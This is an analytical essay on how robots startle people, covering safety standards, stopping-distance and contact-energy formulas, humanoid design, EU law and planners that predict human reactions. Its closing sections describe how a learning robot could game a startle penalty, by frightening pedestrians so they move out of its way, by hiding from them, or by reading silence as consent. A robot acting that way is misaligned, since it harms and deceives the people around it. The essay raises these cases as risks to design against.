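But the list doesn't tell the designer how to estimate a reflex or how often one is acceptable. Reflexes get one line, while limits on contact fill a 12-page annex. A separate list of the minimum hazards that a risk assessment must consider includes the robot's speed and shape and the operator's location and motion, but not reflexes. A company could therefore count as having considered reflex behaviour whether it filmed its workers' first encounters with an arm and counted the flinches or simply wrote "operators will receive training".

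The specification also requires designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" contact, including unintended contact. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues argue in *Safe Robot Reflexes* that current laws and standards exclude unforeseen events and treat them as invalid operation. It therefore matters whether startle counts as unforeseen. Coders in the Munich experiments repeatedly saw people startle at an approaching arm, so it would now be hard to argue that a designer could not have foreseen it.

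In a factory, the designer has to identify who will have access to the robot, decide what training they need and consider keeping everyone else out. The same trained people then meet the robot every day, so their startle reflex should habituate. On a pavement, the designer can't choose or train the people who meet the robot, and they change from day to day. The specification excludes non-industrial robots, though it notes that its principles may be useful elsewhere.

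### The protective distance

For speed and separation monitoring, the robot must start to slow down early enough to stop before a person can reach it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the specification's formula for the distance this takes:

*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

The table uses an invented example. A robot moves towards a person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to detect them and command the brakes, and then slows at a constant rate, stopping after another 0.3 seconds.

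| Term | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *S*h | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m |
| *S*r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
| *S*s | The robot's movement while it brakes | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.05 m |
| *Z*d | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.05 m |
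| *Z*r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Almost 0 |
| *S*p | Protective distance | 1.25 m |

The person's movement accounts for nearly two-thirds of the distance. The formula assumes that they walk straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second for the whole half-second, covering 0.8 metres. If the robot slows to 0.25 metres per second and brakes equally hard, the total falls to about 0.6 metres, and the person's share rises to almost three-quarters. *Z*r is tiny because a robot measures its own joint positions precisely, typically to within about 0.1 millimetres according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*.

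The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to put light curtains, pressure mats and other safeguards. The edition that came into force in November 2024, explained in Drives and Controls' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025), uses 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching arm. Designers first calculate the safeguard's distance from the hazard using the higher speed. If the result is more than half a metre, they may recalculate with the lower speed, but the distance must still be at least half a metre. For a machine that takes 0.3 seconds to stop, with no other allowances, the first calculation gives 60 centimetres and the second 48, so the safeguard can go 50 centimetres from the hazard. Bricher and Müller's *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (2025) uses the same two speeds, switching between them at half a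 metre, for robots that can't measure how fast a person is moving.

The 2024 edition also has a formula for machines that move towards people. It adds the distance that the hazard travels, allowing for any acceleration possible while the safety controls respond, but assumes that the person moves at a constant speed.

### How much of a startle the walking speed covers

A constant 1.6 metres per second is a generous assumption for someone who startles on the spot. If their head jerks towards the robot at 1 metre per second for 0.2 seconds, it moves 20 centimetres, a quarter of the 80 centimetres allowed in the example. A hand thrown out at 4 metres per second for 0.1 seconds would move 40 centimetres, half the allowance. These speeds are illustrative, but a startle is so brief that the movement would have to be extremely fast to use up the allowance.

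This protection depends on assuming that a person might start walking at any moment. A more efficient robot could measure people's speed and predict that someone standing still will stay still. In the example, *S*h would then be zero and the protective distance would shrink to 45 centimetres. The robot needs 35 centimetres of that to stop, so a 20-centimetre jerk of the head would cause a collision. A robot could easily make this prediction about someone absorbed in a phone, who is also likely to startle.

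The fixed speed doesn't cover everything a startled person might do. In its summary of the 2024 edition, ISO excludes running, jumping and falling. It describes the standard's speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but notes that other kinds of approach can be faster. A startle can make someone leap aside, and it may contribute to a fall. When a standing adult topples over, their head can reach more than 5 metres per second just before it lands, over three times the walking speed. Even if the robot has stopped in time, a person can be hurt by falling onto it.

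The standard also applies only to people aged 14 and over. This is reasonable for a factory, but younger children can be near robots elsewhere. In China, a performing robot injured a five-year-old girl, who lost four teeth.

A bigger gap is that the formula assumes the robot's behaviour affects how long it takes to stop, but not what the person does. A robot may therefore approach at 1 metre per second until it is 1.25 metres away and then halt within a third of a second, which could surprise someone. The specification defines the protective distance as the gap between a person and any "moving hazardous part" of the robot. A humanoid standing still behind a pedestrian, as in Macau, has no moving part, so it could be at arm's length and still comply.

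Predicting a startle would also require better sensors. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose thermal cameras because commercial monitoring systems have great difficulty telling a person from an automated cart. Their cameras could detect an operator up to 4 metres away. But recognising a warm object as a person isn't enough to judge whether that person has seen the robot.

Bricher and Müller go further, using a depth camera and neural networks to locate individual body parts. Their framework lets the robot slow down instead of stopping, to a speed at which contact would stay within the force and pressure limits for the nearest body part. In a screwdriving task, this cut the time per cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. But a startle can change which part is nearest. If a worker's hand is closest to the robot arm, the robot may be moving at a speed that is safe for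 a hand when a startle carries the head forward and down. A cautious version would use the strictest limit among the body parts that could reach the arm before the robot slowed down. Reactions in the blink map are stronger near the face, which would be another reason to be strict about the head.

### When contact is allowed

An arm that works within a few centimetres of someone can't keep a protective distance of half a metre or more, so it has to rely on power and force limiting. The specification treats a collision as two masses pressing together through a spring. One mass is the body part, the other is the moving part of the robot, and the spring is the soft tissue between them. The energy of the contact is

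*E* = ½ μ *v*²

where *v* is the relative speed of the two masses and μ is their reduced mass:

μ = 1 / (1/*m*H + 1/*m*R)

Here *m*H is the effective mass of the body part. The robot's effective mass, *m*R, is half the total mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it is carrying. If the tissue has stiffness *k*, all this energy goes into compressing it, and the peak force is

*F* = *v* √(μ*k*)

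The force therefore rises in proportion to speed. To find a speed limit, the designer sets the force to the highest value permitted for that part of the body and solves for *v*.

Suppose a robot with 16 kilograms of moving parts carries a 2-kilogram tool, so *m*R is 10 kilograms, and it hits a 4.4-kilogram head. The reduced mass is then about 3.1 kilograms. The head speed used below, 0.75 metres per second, is illustrative and was not measured in startled people.

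| What happens | Relative speed | Energy | Compared with a still head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot moves at 0.25 m/s and the head is still | 0.25 m/s | 0.10 J | 1 |
| The robot moves at 0.25 m/s and the head jerks towards it | 1.00 m/s | 1.53 J | 16 times |
| The robot has stopped and the head jerks towards it | 0.75 m/s | 0.86 J | 9 times |

The jerk quadruples the relative speed and the peak force, and it makes the contact energy sixteen times higher. If the robot stops before contact, the energy is still nine times what the designer expected. With these numbers, most of the added danger comes from the person's movement, so preventing the startle would do more good than braking after it.

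The formula can account for a startled person's movement because it uses relative speed. But the specification's annex gives only masses, stiffnesses and force limits for parts of the body, not speeds for a startled person. A designer who enters the robot's own speed as *v* assumes that the person is standing still. The designer could easily add the person's speed, entering 0.25 plus 0.75, for example, but no one has measured what the second number should be.

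The annex gives no limit for a brief blow to the face or skull when the head is free to move. Instead, the specification requires designers to prevent contact there wherever reasonably practicable. A designer might arrange the work so that the arm passes only near the hands and forearms, which is a good solution unless something makes the worker duck. The greater risk may be that a startle moves the head, at whatever speed, to a place where the designer assumed it would never be.

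The specification does assume that people can move away from some kinds of contact. It generally allows up to twice as much force when a body part "can recoil or retract" as when the contact clamps it. The higher limit makes sense if the space behind the person is empty, but a worker who jerks an elbow back from a robot arm may hit a shelf or another robot.

Vorndamme and colleagues divide a collision into phases. In the first, the force depends on the masses, speeds and padding involved, and the impact happens too quickly for the robot's controls to reduce that force. This helps explain why the robot's speed has to be safe before contact. In the slower second phase, the robot can still limit how hard it presses. Most injuries, and especially deaths, happen in this phase, when a machine crushes someone, which is why an immediate stop became the only standardised reaction to a collision. But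 a stopped arm can also trap a person against something, so Vorndamme and colleagues propose choosing between several responses according to the situation. Their paper opens with a picture of a worker who makes a collision unavoidable by reaching abruptly for a tool. A startled worker could also make a collision unavoidable, by moving their head rather than their hand.

### Robots that leave the factory

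ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots: mobile servants, wearable aids and machines that carry people. It treats mental stress itself as a hazard, which is appropriate for robots used in homes around untrained people. A revision widens the scope to service robots in general, so it would suit a robot in a shop or hospital better.

Stress is much harder to test for than a collision. A laboratory can press a force sensor against a robot's gripper and measure the force in newtons. If a manufacturer has to show that its robot does not cause undue stress, the cheapest evidence is a questionnaire, which can miss a flinch. Manufacturers are unlikely to record muscle activity or film people's first encounters with a robot unless a standard requires it.

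Legged robots raise a more basic problem, because stopping doesn't make them safe. An industrial arm can cut its power and lock its brakes, but a biped that loses power falls over. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that earlier versions of Digit keep their motors powered during an emergency stop until they have come to rest without toppling. This could lengthen the stopping time in the protective-distance formula, and every extra tenth of a second adds 16 centimetres for the person's movement alone. If the robot falls anyway, a distance calculated from its walking speed may be useless, because a machine 1.8 metres tall can hit someone 1.25 metres away without taking a step.

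Agility proposed a new ISO standard for "dynamically stable industrial mobile manipulators", according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The resulting project, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that actively balance on legs or wheels, and should fill the gap in standards on robots falling. Because it is for industrial robots, it would not cover a robot on a residential street.

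In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller and co-authors, 2025), a study group at the engineering association IEEE argues that most existing standards assume robots that are fixed or stable when they stop, and don't fully cover how people react to humanoids socially and psychologically. The group surveyed more than 160 humanoid models, which averaged 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. All but two manufacturers covered their robots in hard metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. The group wants new guidance on interaction, including on how safe people feel ("perceived safety").

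The study group also worries that a lifelike robot will make people trust it too much. Someone who overtrusts a robot may feel safe, ignore it and then jump when it moves.

Research has a similar bias. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, with much less work on standards and social effects. Startle doesn't fit neatly into either the physical or the social category, because it starts as a psychological effect and can end in a physical injury.

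### A humanoid that sits down when people come near

Agility Robotics has had to design for people before the humanoid standard is ready. According to its *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety (safety that depends on the control system working correctly). Later models worked behind physical barriers, which keep people at a distance and probably prevent most startles too. On 15 September 2026, the company announced Digit 5, which is meant to work without barriers (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026).

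凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) reports that Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms. That weight is almost twice the average in the IEEE survey. According to the company, quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In a promotional video, it drops down when a person comes round a corner. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) adds that it gives visual and sound signals when it is about to move.

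Sitting reduces both how far a robot can topple and how much energy it could release by falling. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up when it stands and 0.5 metres up when it sits (plausible guesses), that energy drops from about 1,140 joules to 630. Either figure is hundreds of times the energy in the head example, so for a robot this heavy, preventing a fall matters far more than fine adjustments to its arm speed.

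But the squat is also a sudden movement by a large machine just as a person comes into view, so it might startle them.

The movement would probably be less alarming than most others at the same speed, because the robot's head and hands move down, away from the person's face, and the robot shrinks in their view, the opposite of looming. People walked closer to the small humanoid Nao when it was sitting than when it was standing. Tangermann found the video "oddly reassuring", but someone watching a clip knows that a robot is about to do something, and the worker at the corner may not.

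The robot comes into view when the worker steps round the corner, so the worker's own movement sets the timing, as the woman's did in Macau when she turned. Perhaps a quarter of a second later, the robot drops. If its head falls 70 centimetres in half a second, it averages 1.4 metres per second. If the legs or body hit the floor with a bang, the noise could startle someone who would have ignored the movement. Digit 5 also has more humanlike legs than its predecessor, whose knees bent backwards, so its knees may now come forward as it sits. A worker standing close in front of it could see its head move away and its knees move closer.

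A slower squat should be gentler, but it needs more warning. Suppose the robot takes 0.2 seconds to detect a worker who keeps walking at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot squats in half a second, the worker covers 1.1 metres before it is down. If it takes 2 seconds, the worker covers 3.5 metres, and around a blind corner the robot may not have that much room. If it has only a metre to spare and is balanced, it should probably just stop, then squat once the person has visibly noticed it.

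Sensors outside the robot could provide the extra time. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross) describes separation monitoring as a job for external systems that observe the whole workcell, but a walking robot can leave its workcell. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility has since partnered with FORT Robotics to let Digit detect more than its own sensors can. A camera on the far side of the corner could let the robot sit down slowly before the worker sees it. The partnership also adds a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately. This is useful if a robot malfunctions, but a supervisor is unlikely to anticipate a startle and press the pendant in time.

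The robot may startle people more when it stands up again than when it sits down. As it rises to 1.81 metres, it quickly fills more of a nearby person's view, and someone who has been working beside it for ten minutes may have stopped paying attention to it. The signals it gives before moving should help, as long as they start softly.

A fair test would film people meeting the robot for the first time, before they get used to it, and compare their reactions when it squats quickly, squats slowly or just stops.

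### Psychological stress in European law

Koetsier reports that Agility's Digit 5 will ship in 2027, and Claims Journal reports that the company plans to expand in Europe early that year. Around the same time, on 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace the Machinery Directive.

The directive already required manufacturers to minimise the psychological stress that a machine's operators face, and the regulation keeps this duty. Under the heading of moving parts, it also requires manufacturers to adapt their protective measures to the psychological stress that interaction with the machine may cause, whether people share a space with it or work with it directly. This placement is helpful for startle because it puts a person's mental reaction alongside the risk of being hit. The regulation also calls for machines that act autonomously and change their own behaviour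 to respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are going to do. The signals Digit gives before it moves look like an attempt at this communication.

The law defines an operator as someone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, so a passer-by is not one. The requirement on moving parts doesn't mention operators, so it probably protects passers-by too. It is less clear whether a single fright counts as psychological stress, which more naturally suggests months of strain on a worker. But the woman in Macau went to hospital after one encounter, so a court might well decide that it does.

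Manufacturers usually show that they comply with European machinery law by following a recognised technical standard. The duty to limit stress will therefore have little practical effect until a standard specifies how to measure stress, either by asking people how they felt or by recording whether they flinched.

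## Robots that plan for the reaction they want

For about a decade, some roboticists have built planners that predict how people will respond to a robot's actions and pick the action that leads to the best response, called the intended reaction. The intended reaction might be a driver slowing to let a car merge, or someone taking a cup that a robot holds out. The protective-distance formula in the safety standards, by contrast, assumes that a person will move the same way whatever the robot does.

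These planners already predict how a person will respond before the robot moves, which is much of what predicting a startle requires. But they model people as choosing their responses, and startling is involuntary.

### A car that plans for the driver's response

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues argued that self-driving cars were too defensive because they predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of the way. Their planner accounts for other drivers' reactions to the car.

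It models a driver as maximising a reward made up of five weighted features: keeping away from the road's edges, staying in the middle of the lane, driving near the speed limit, pointing along the road and not hitting the other car. To find the weights, the researchers recorded one person driving in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that best explains a person's behaviour.

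Let *r* be the car's plan for the next few moments and *h* the driver's. The driver's best response to *r* is

*B*(*r*) = the *h* that maximises *R*H(*r*, *h*)

where *R*H is the driver's reward. The car then picks

*r*best = the *r* that maximises *R*R(*r*, *B*(*r*))

where *R*R is the car's own reward. One optimisation is nested in the other, because the planner has to solve the driver's problem to evaluate each of its own plans.

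Suppose the car can either merge in front of a driver or wait. If the car merges, the driver scores −1 for braking gently and −100 for carrying on and crashing, so the model predicts braking. If the car waits, the driver's best response is to carry on. The planner compares "merge and brake" with "wait and carry on" and picks whichever gives the car more reward. Real steering and acceleration vary continuously, so the planner calculates how a small change in its plan would shift the driver's best response, and uses this to improve the plan repeatedly. The car carries out the first action in the plan, observes what the driver does and plans again.

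*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) explains that the model is this simple because a full game, in which the car and the driver each try to influence the other, would take too long to solve, and because people don't solve such games in everyday life. The model's driver therefore takes the car's plan as fixed and responds to it.

For startle, a more important simplification is that the model assumes the driver knows the car's actual plan, as *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out. A driver who already knows what the car is about to do can't be surprised by it, so the model rules out surprise.

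### Ten drivers in a simulator

The planner produced some recognisable manoeuvres. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, straddled two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. The researchers didn't program these movements, but for the experiments they specified the reactions they wanted by adding a term to the car's reward. To make the driver slow down, for example, they added the negative square of the driver's speed.

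Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then tried the simulator, which had a steering wheel and pedals and showed the road from above. Compared with a planner without the extra term, this one made them drive more slowly, move left or right as intended, and cross the intersection first more often. Their behavior changed in the intended ways but did not match the model exactly.

These results show that a car can use a rough model of drivers to influence them. The outcomes measured were speed, position and who crossed first, so they don't show how the drivers felt. The reward for slowing the driver would also be higher if the car frightened them into braking hard. If a driver eases off from 20 metres per second to 18, the extra term is −324, but if they brake in a panic to 10, it is −100, which is a better score.

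A car seen from above on a screen is unlikely to startle anyone, so this was not a flaw in the experiment. It would matter for a humanoid that used a similar reward to get people to step aside.

### Arm movements that show where they are going

A robot can also influence people by making its intentions clear. Motion is legible if someone watching can quickly and confidently tell what the robot is trying to do. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested legible arm movements on people who had to work out which cup a robot was reaching for.

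Their model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Partway through a movement, the probability that an observer assigns to a goal *G* is proportional to

exp(−detour to *G*) × P(*G*)

where P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish at *G*, minus the cheapest way to reach *G* from the start. The cost of a path depends on the arm's squared velocity, added up over time.

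Suppose a robot arm is equally likely to be reaching for either of two cups, and its path so far is a detour of 0.2 if the goal is the right cup and 1.2 if it is the left. The observer gives the right cup a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the arm swings wider to the right, the detours might become 0.4 and 2.4, which raises the probability to 88%. The wider movement is less efficient but makes the goal clearer. A legible planner maximises the probability that the observer gives the true goal along the whole path, with most weight on the beginning.

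In the experiment, 18 people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person gathered ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Each person worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable (the most efficient path) and functional (any path that reached the cup without a collision). When two cups were close together, people identified the right one about 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 showed this improvement. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference.

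People gave legible and predictable motion the same ratings for safety and comfort, though. They also didn't finish the task reliably sooner with legible motion, partly because some looked back at the robot to check their guess. A person who knows which cup an arm is heading for still doesn't know how fast it will move or how close it will come.

Dragan and colleagues made the functional motion hard to read by choosing the least legible of several paths. In response, some people leaned back and took a curved route to the tray, and many looked surprised when the robot started moving. The researchers don't say how many people reacted in these ways. Most people were comfortable enough to keep working while the arm moved, and the researchers suggest that being in a laboratory may have led them to trust the robot too much.

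Legible motion should reduce surprise about where an arm is going, but it doesn't prevent an abrupt start. Its wider swing could also bring the arm closer to someone's face, and a planner would need a separate penalty to prevent that.

### Where a robot is going and how it will pass

In a corridor, a robot's destination is usually obvious, but people want to know which side it will pass them on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared signalling the destination with signalling the passing side. In the study, 45 people repeatedly walked past a wheeled robot moving at 0.33 metres per second in a hallway 2 metres wide. Each person encountered the robot running five versions of its planner.

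| What the robot's motion signalled | Competence (out of 9) | Discomfort (out of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its destination | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| A passing side fixed in advance | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| A passing side chosen to suit the person | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| The passing side already emerging | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Nothing in particular | 5.1 | 2.5 |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. It also produced the most abrupt walking, and people said they felt they were about to bump into the robot. The two planners that adapted to the person got the highest competence ratings. One planner improved both effectiveness and comfort.

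A second study, also with 45 people, added a distraction. Legible motion still helped people walk smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently show the benefit. As with the tea orders, measuring only what people did or only what they said would have led to a different conclusion.

Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a number, λ, which divides the costs in a formula like the one for the cups. If the costs of two possible intentions differ by 1, an attentive observer with λ = 1 gives the likelier one a probability of 73%, while a distracted observer with λ = 5 gives it only 55%. As λ grows, the observer's judgment approaches a random guess. This is a sensible model of how distraction makes a robot harder to understand, but it leaves out how people startle when they finally notice the robot.

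As in the virtual-reality experiment on arm speed, the researchers averaged people's movement over each whole trial, which would also have hidden a brief flinch.

### Influence over many encounters

The 2016 planner treated each encounter as a single event and the driver as having fixed preferences. Recent work deals with people who learn about the robot and change their behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes earlier methods as combining an optimiser with a model of human reactions to choose actions that "manipulate the user". Those methods can stop working when the same people meet the same robot every day.

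Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a planner for cars that repeatedly merge in front of the same driver. It estimates how far the driver expects the car to give way, and weighs two costs:

*C* = β*C*influence + (1 − β)*C*trust

The influence cost is low when the driver is unsure what the car will do, and the trust cost is low when the driver can tell that the car will be accommodating. β sets the balance between them, from pure trust at 0 to pure influence at 1. An adaptive version switches to influence when fewer than 60% of recent merges succeed or when the driver has come to expect the car to yield. In every version, avoiding collisions is a strict requirement.

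Thirty people each drove through 20 merges with every version in a simulator and rated them out of 7.

| Median rating | Trust version | Influence version | Adaptive version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I felt comfortable" | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| "Tense or uneasy" | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Trust in the car's safety | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Drivers increasingly refused to let the car in when it used the trust version. They kept yielding to the influence version, but it left them tense. The adaptive version was about as good at getting drivers to yield and kept somewhat more of their trust, but it left them just as tense. A company that judged these planners only by successful merges would choose one of the two that left drivers tense.

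The influence version works by being unpredictable, which is worrying because fear and uncertainty can strengthen the startle reflex. Pandey and colleagues found that people felt safer when a robot behaved predictably and consistently. In simulations by Mun and colleagues, an assertive but predictable car did no better than the trusting one, which suggests that unpredictability made drivers yield. But the researchers had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when they were unsure, so the result partly follows from that assumption.

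Other recent planners use influence for different purposes. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots steer people into situations where what they do reveals their goals. This could help a robot avoid surprising someone, as long as the manoeuvre itself is not alarming. In *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya (2025) combines influence with safe control and reports more efficient interactions without a loss of safety.

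The main changes since 2016 are that researchers now study repeated encounters and distracted people, and that some include trust in the planner's objective. But a planner that measures trust and comfort still doesn't estimate whether someone will flinch.

### What a model of chosen responses leaves out

Let *a* be the robot's action, *u* the person's chosen response, and *s* a startle, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the response has a benefit *B*(*u*) and a startle has a cost *c*, the expected value of the action is

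*V*(*a*) = E[*B*(*u*) | *a*] − *c* × P(*s* = 1 | *a*)

where E means the average over the possible responses. A planner that models only *u* calculates the first term and drops the second. This does no harm if every action startles people equally often, because the missing term then lowers every value by the same amount. Otherwise, the planner may prefer the wrong action.

More data on people's choices won't fix this, because people can make the same choices whether they startle often or rarely. The same is true of how they use the stop button.

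Leaving out startle can also make the prediction of *u* less accurate, because a startled person chooses differently. They may respond several seconds late or, if they were already reaching for the cup, grab it too soon. If startles are much more common on the street than in the training data, the planner will predict even deliberate reactions poorly.

A planner that learns people's rewards from their movements could also model a frightened driver as a careless one. If a driver swerves in fright, inverse reinforcement learning has to either treat the swerve as noise or lower its estimate of how much the driver cares about staying in lane.

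*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a term to a car's planning objective for the inconvenience the car causes a human driver. A robot's planner could penalize startling people in the same way, but it would need a separate model of startle, because the paper models the human driver as an optimal planner too.

### Choosing between two handovers

An invented example shows how much the missing term can matter. A robot can hand over an object quickly or slowly. People accept the fast handover 95% of the time, but it startles 20% of them. They accept the slow one 90% of the time, and it startles 3%. If an accepted handover is worth 10, the value of each is

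*V* = 10 × P(accept) − *c* × P(startle)

| Cost of a startle (*c*) | Fast handover | Slow handover | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.0 | Fast |
| 2.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 | About equal |
| 20 | 5.5 | 8.4 | Slow |

The two handovers score equally when 9.5 − 0.20*c* = 9.0 − 0.03*c*, which gives *c* = 0.5/0.17, or about 2.9. The slow handover is better if avoiding one startle is worth more than about 29% of a successful handover. In every 100 attempts, the fast handover delivers five more objects than the slow one and startles 17 more people. Given the choice in those terms, most people would probably choose the slow one.

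Most of these startles would not show up in the acceptance record. Because 95% of people accept the fast handover and 20% startle, at least 15% do both. So at least three-quarters of the people who startle still take the object, and the robot records those handovers as successes.

A designer still has to decide how large a penalty to assign to a startle. Most startles do little harm, but a few could cause a fall or spill a hot drink. If one startle in 500 led to an injury as bad as losing 1,000 successful handovers, each worth 10, the penalty for injuries alone would be 10,000/500, or 20 per startle. For an empty paper cup and a seated adult, the penalty might be below 2.9, and the fast handover would be the reasonable choice.

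A planner should include the penalty *c* even when its value is unknown, because leaving it out amounts to treating it as certainly zero. Dragan argues in her 2017 overview that robots should be uncertain about their objectives, since people are bad at specifying what they want. If *c* were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, its average would be 10, and the slow option would win by 8.7 to 7.5.

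A designer could avoid choosing how much weight to give a startle by capping its probability, as the Munich researchers did at 15%. That limit would rule out the fast handover. A cap is easier to explain than a weight, but it treats a 14% chance of a startle as no worse than a 1% chance.

As in the Macau demonstrations, a low average can hide a small group who fare much worse. *PopNavShift* (2026) tests robot navigation on populations of simulated pedestrians who behave differently, and reports the delay for the worst-affected tenth as well as the average. The same approach would suit studies of startle.

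### How fear can look like success

A penalty for startling people only works if the robot can detect when they are startled. With several common measures, it could mistake a frightened person for a satisfied one. The table separates researchers' observations from inferences about how a robot might learn.

| Signal | Observed | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody presses the stop button | People wearing extra robotic arms left it alone even when some approaches scared them | A planner could read the silence as consent |
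| The person smiles | Coders in Munich treated a smile of relief as a sign of startle or surprise | An emotion detector could score it as enjoyment |
| People who stay give good ratings | No direct evidence for these robots | Frightened people leave, and the robot learns only from the rest |
| People get out of the way | Drivers yielded more to an influence planner that made them tense | A robot rewarded for a clear path could learn to frighten people |

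Silence is especially weak evidence of consent when a robot imitates social behaviour. Berzuk (2025) argues in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that such robots can trigger people's social instincts, which makes it difficult for anyone to give informed consent to the interaction. Someone may keep quiet because of the same instincts that lead them to put up with a stranger standing too close.

A robot's measured startle rate can be much too low if its data omit people who walk away. Suppose it startles 20 people out of 100, and 10 of those 20 leave before it records anything. Its data then contain 10 startles among 90 people, or 11%, so it appears to meet the 15% target even though its true rate is 20%. To avoid this, it would have to record every approach from the start, including the ones that people cut short.

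Most troublingly, a robot might act in ways that frighten people because their reaction clears its path. In simulations for *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), an autonomous car tailgates the car in front to get the driver ahead to change lane. If that fails, the autonomous car has an incentive to change lane itself. The planner chooses tailgating because it helps the car overtake, not because it has a goal of intimidating anyone.

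A learning robot could arrive at similar behaviour by trial and error. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every second it waits. People take 6 seconds to move when it approaches slowly, but jump aside in 2 when it comes up fast and close. The fast approach scores 4 points more each time, so the robot will use it more often. Measuring the delay to pedestrians might not reveal the problem, since someone who leaps aside may lose less time than someone who stops to let the robot by.

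Whether planning for a person's reaction counts as manipulation depends on whose interests it serves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to individual users, suggests that influence can be acceptable if it serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves room to refuse. Making someone jump out of a robot's way fails this test, because the person has no time to refuse. The review also warns that designing robots for acceptance or compliance can favour influencing people over letting them reflect.

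### Objections to penalising startle

If a heavy robot is about to hit someone who hasn't seen it, it should sound a loud horn, even though this may startle them. A planner that penalizes startling people can still choose the horn, because the penalty for a collision can be larger. Suppose the horn has a 50% chance of startling the person, the penalty for startling them is 20, and the penalty for a collision is 1,000. The expected penalty for sounding the horn is 10, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing a collision. The planner should still check whether an earlier, softer warning would be enough, especially because a startled person may move the wrong way.

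A more practical worry is that a robot that avoids alarming anyone will make no progress. Dragan describes self-driving cars that treat people as obstacles and then can't merge or get stuck at four-way stops. Caution has a drawback even when a robot does move, since some drivers in the study by Mun and colleagues took advantage of the trust version. According to *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later summary of the influence work, influencing people can also lead them towards safer outcomes.

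This objection holds for an unlimited penalty, but the slow handover still succeeded 90% of the time. A robot can also influence people without frightening them. The car that backed up at an intersection got drivers to go first by moving away from them, and in the hallway study, adapting to the person's side gave the lowest discomfort. The conflict may be unavoidable in some places, such as a busy merge, but a robot that carries parcels could accept a longer journey.

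The hardest problem is that a robot might reduce the startles it measures without becoming safer. A robot that approached silently from behind and stayed there would startle nobody until they turned round. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception, showing that a planner able to reveal its goal could also conceal it. A robot trained with a penalty for startling people might learn concealment because it lowers the penalty.

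Rewarding legibility as well would discourage the robot from hiding. It would get credit only when a person can tell what it is about to do, and someone who can't see the robot has to guess. The planner would need to estimate what the person can see, or it could get credit for signals that are clear but out of the person's sight. The robot should also never exceed its speed and force limits to improve the startle score.

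A robot that really is gentle could still make people less vigilant. Workers it has never startled may stop looking up when it approaches and be unprepared if it malfunctions. Startling them occasionally would be a poor way to keep them alert, because a startle can itself cause harm and weakens with repetition. It would be better to track how often people glance at the robot over months, and to set its speed on the assumption that they won't look.
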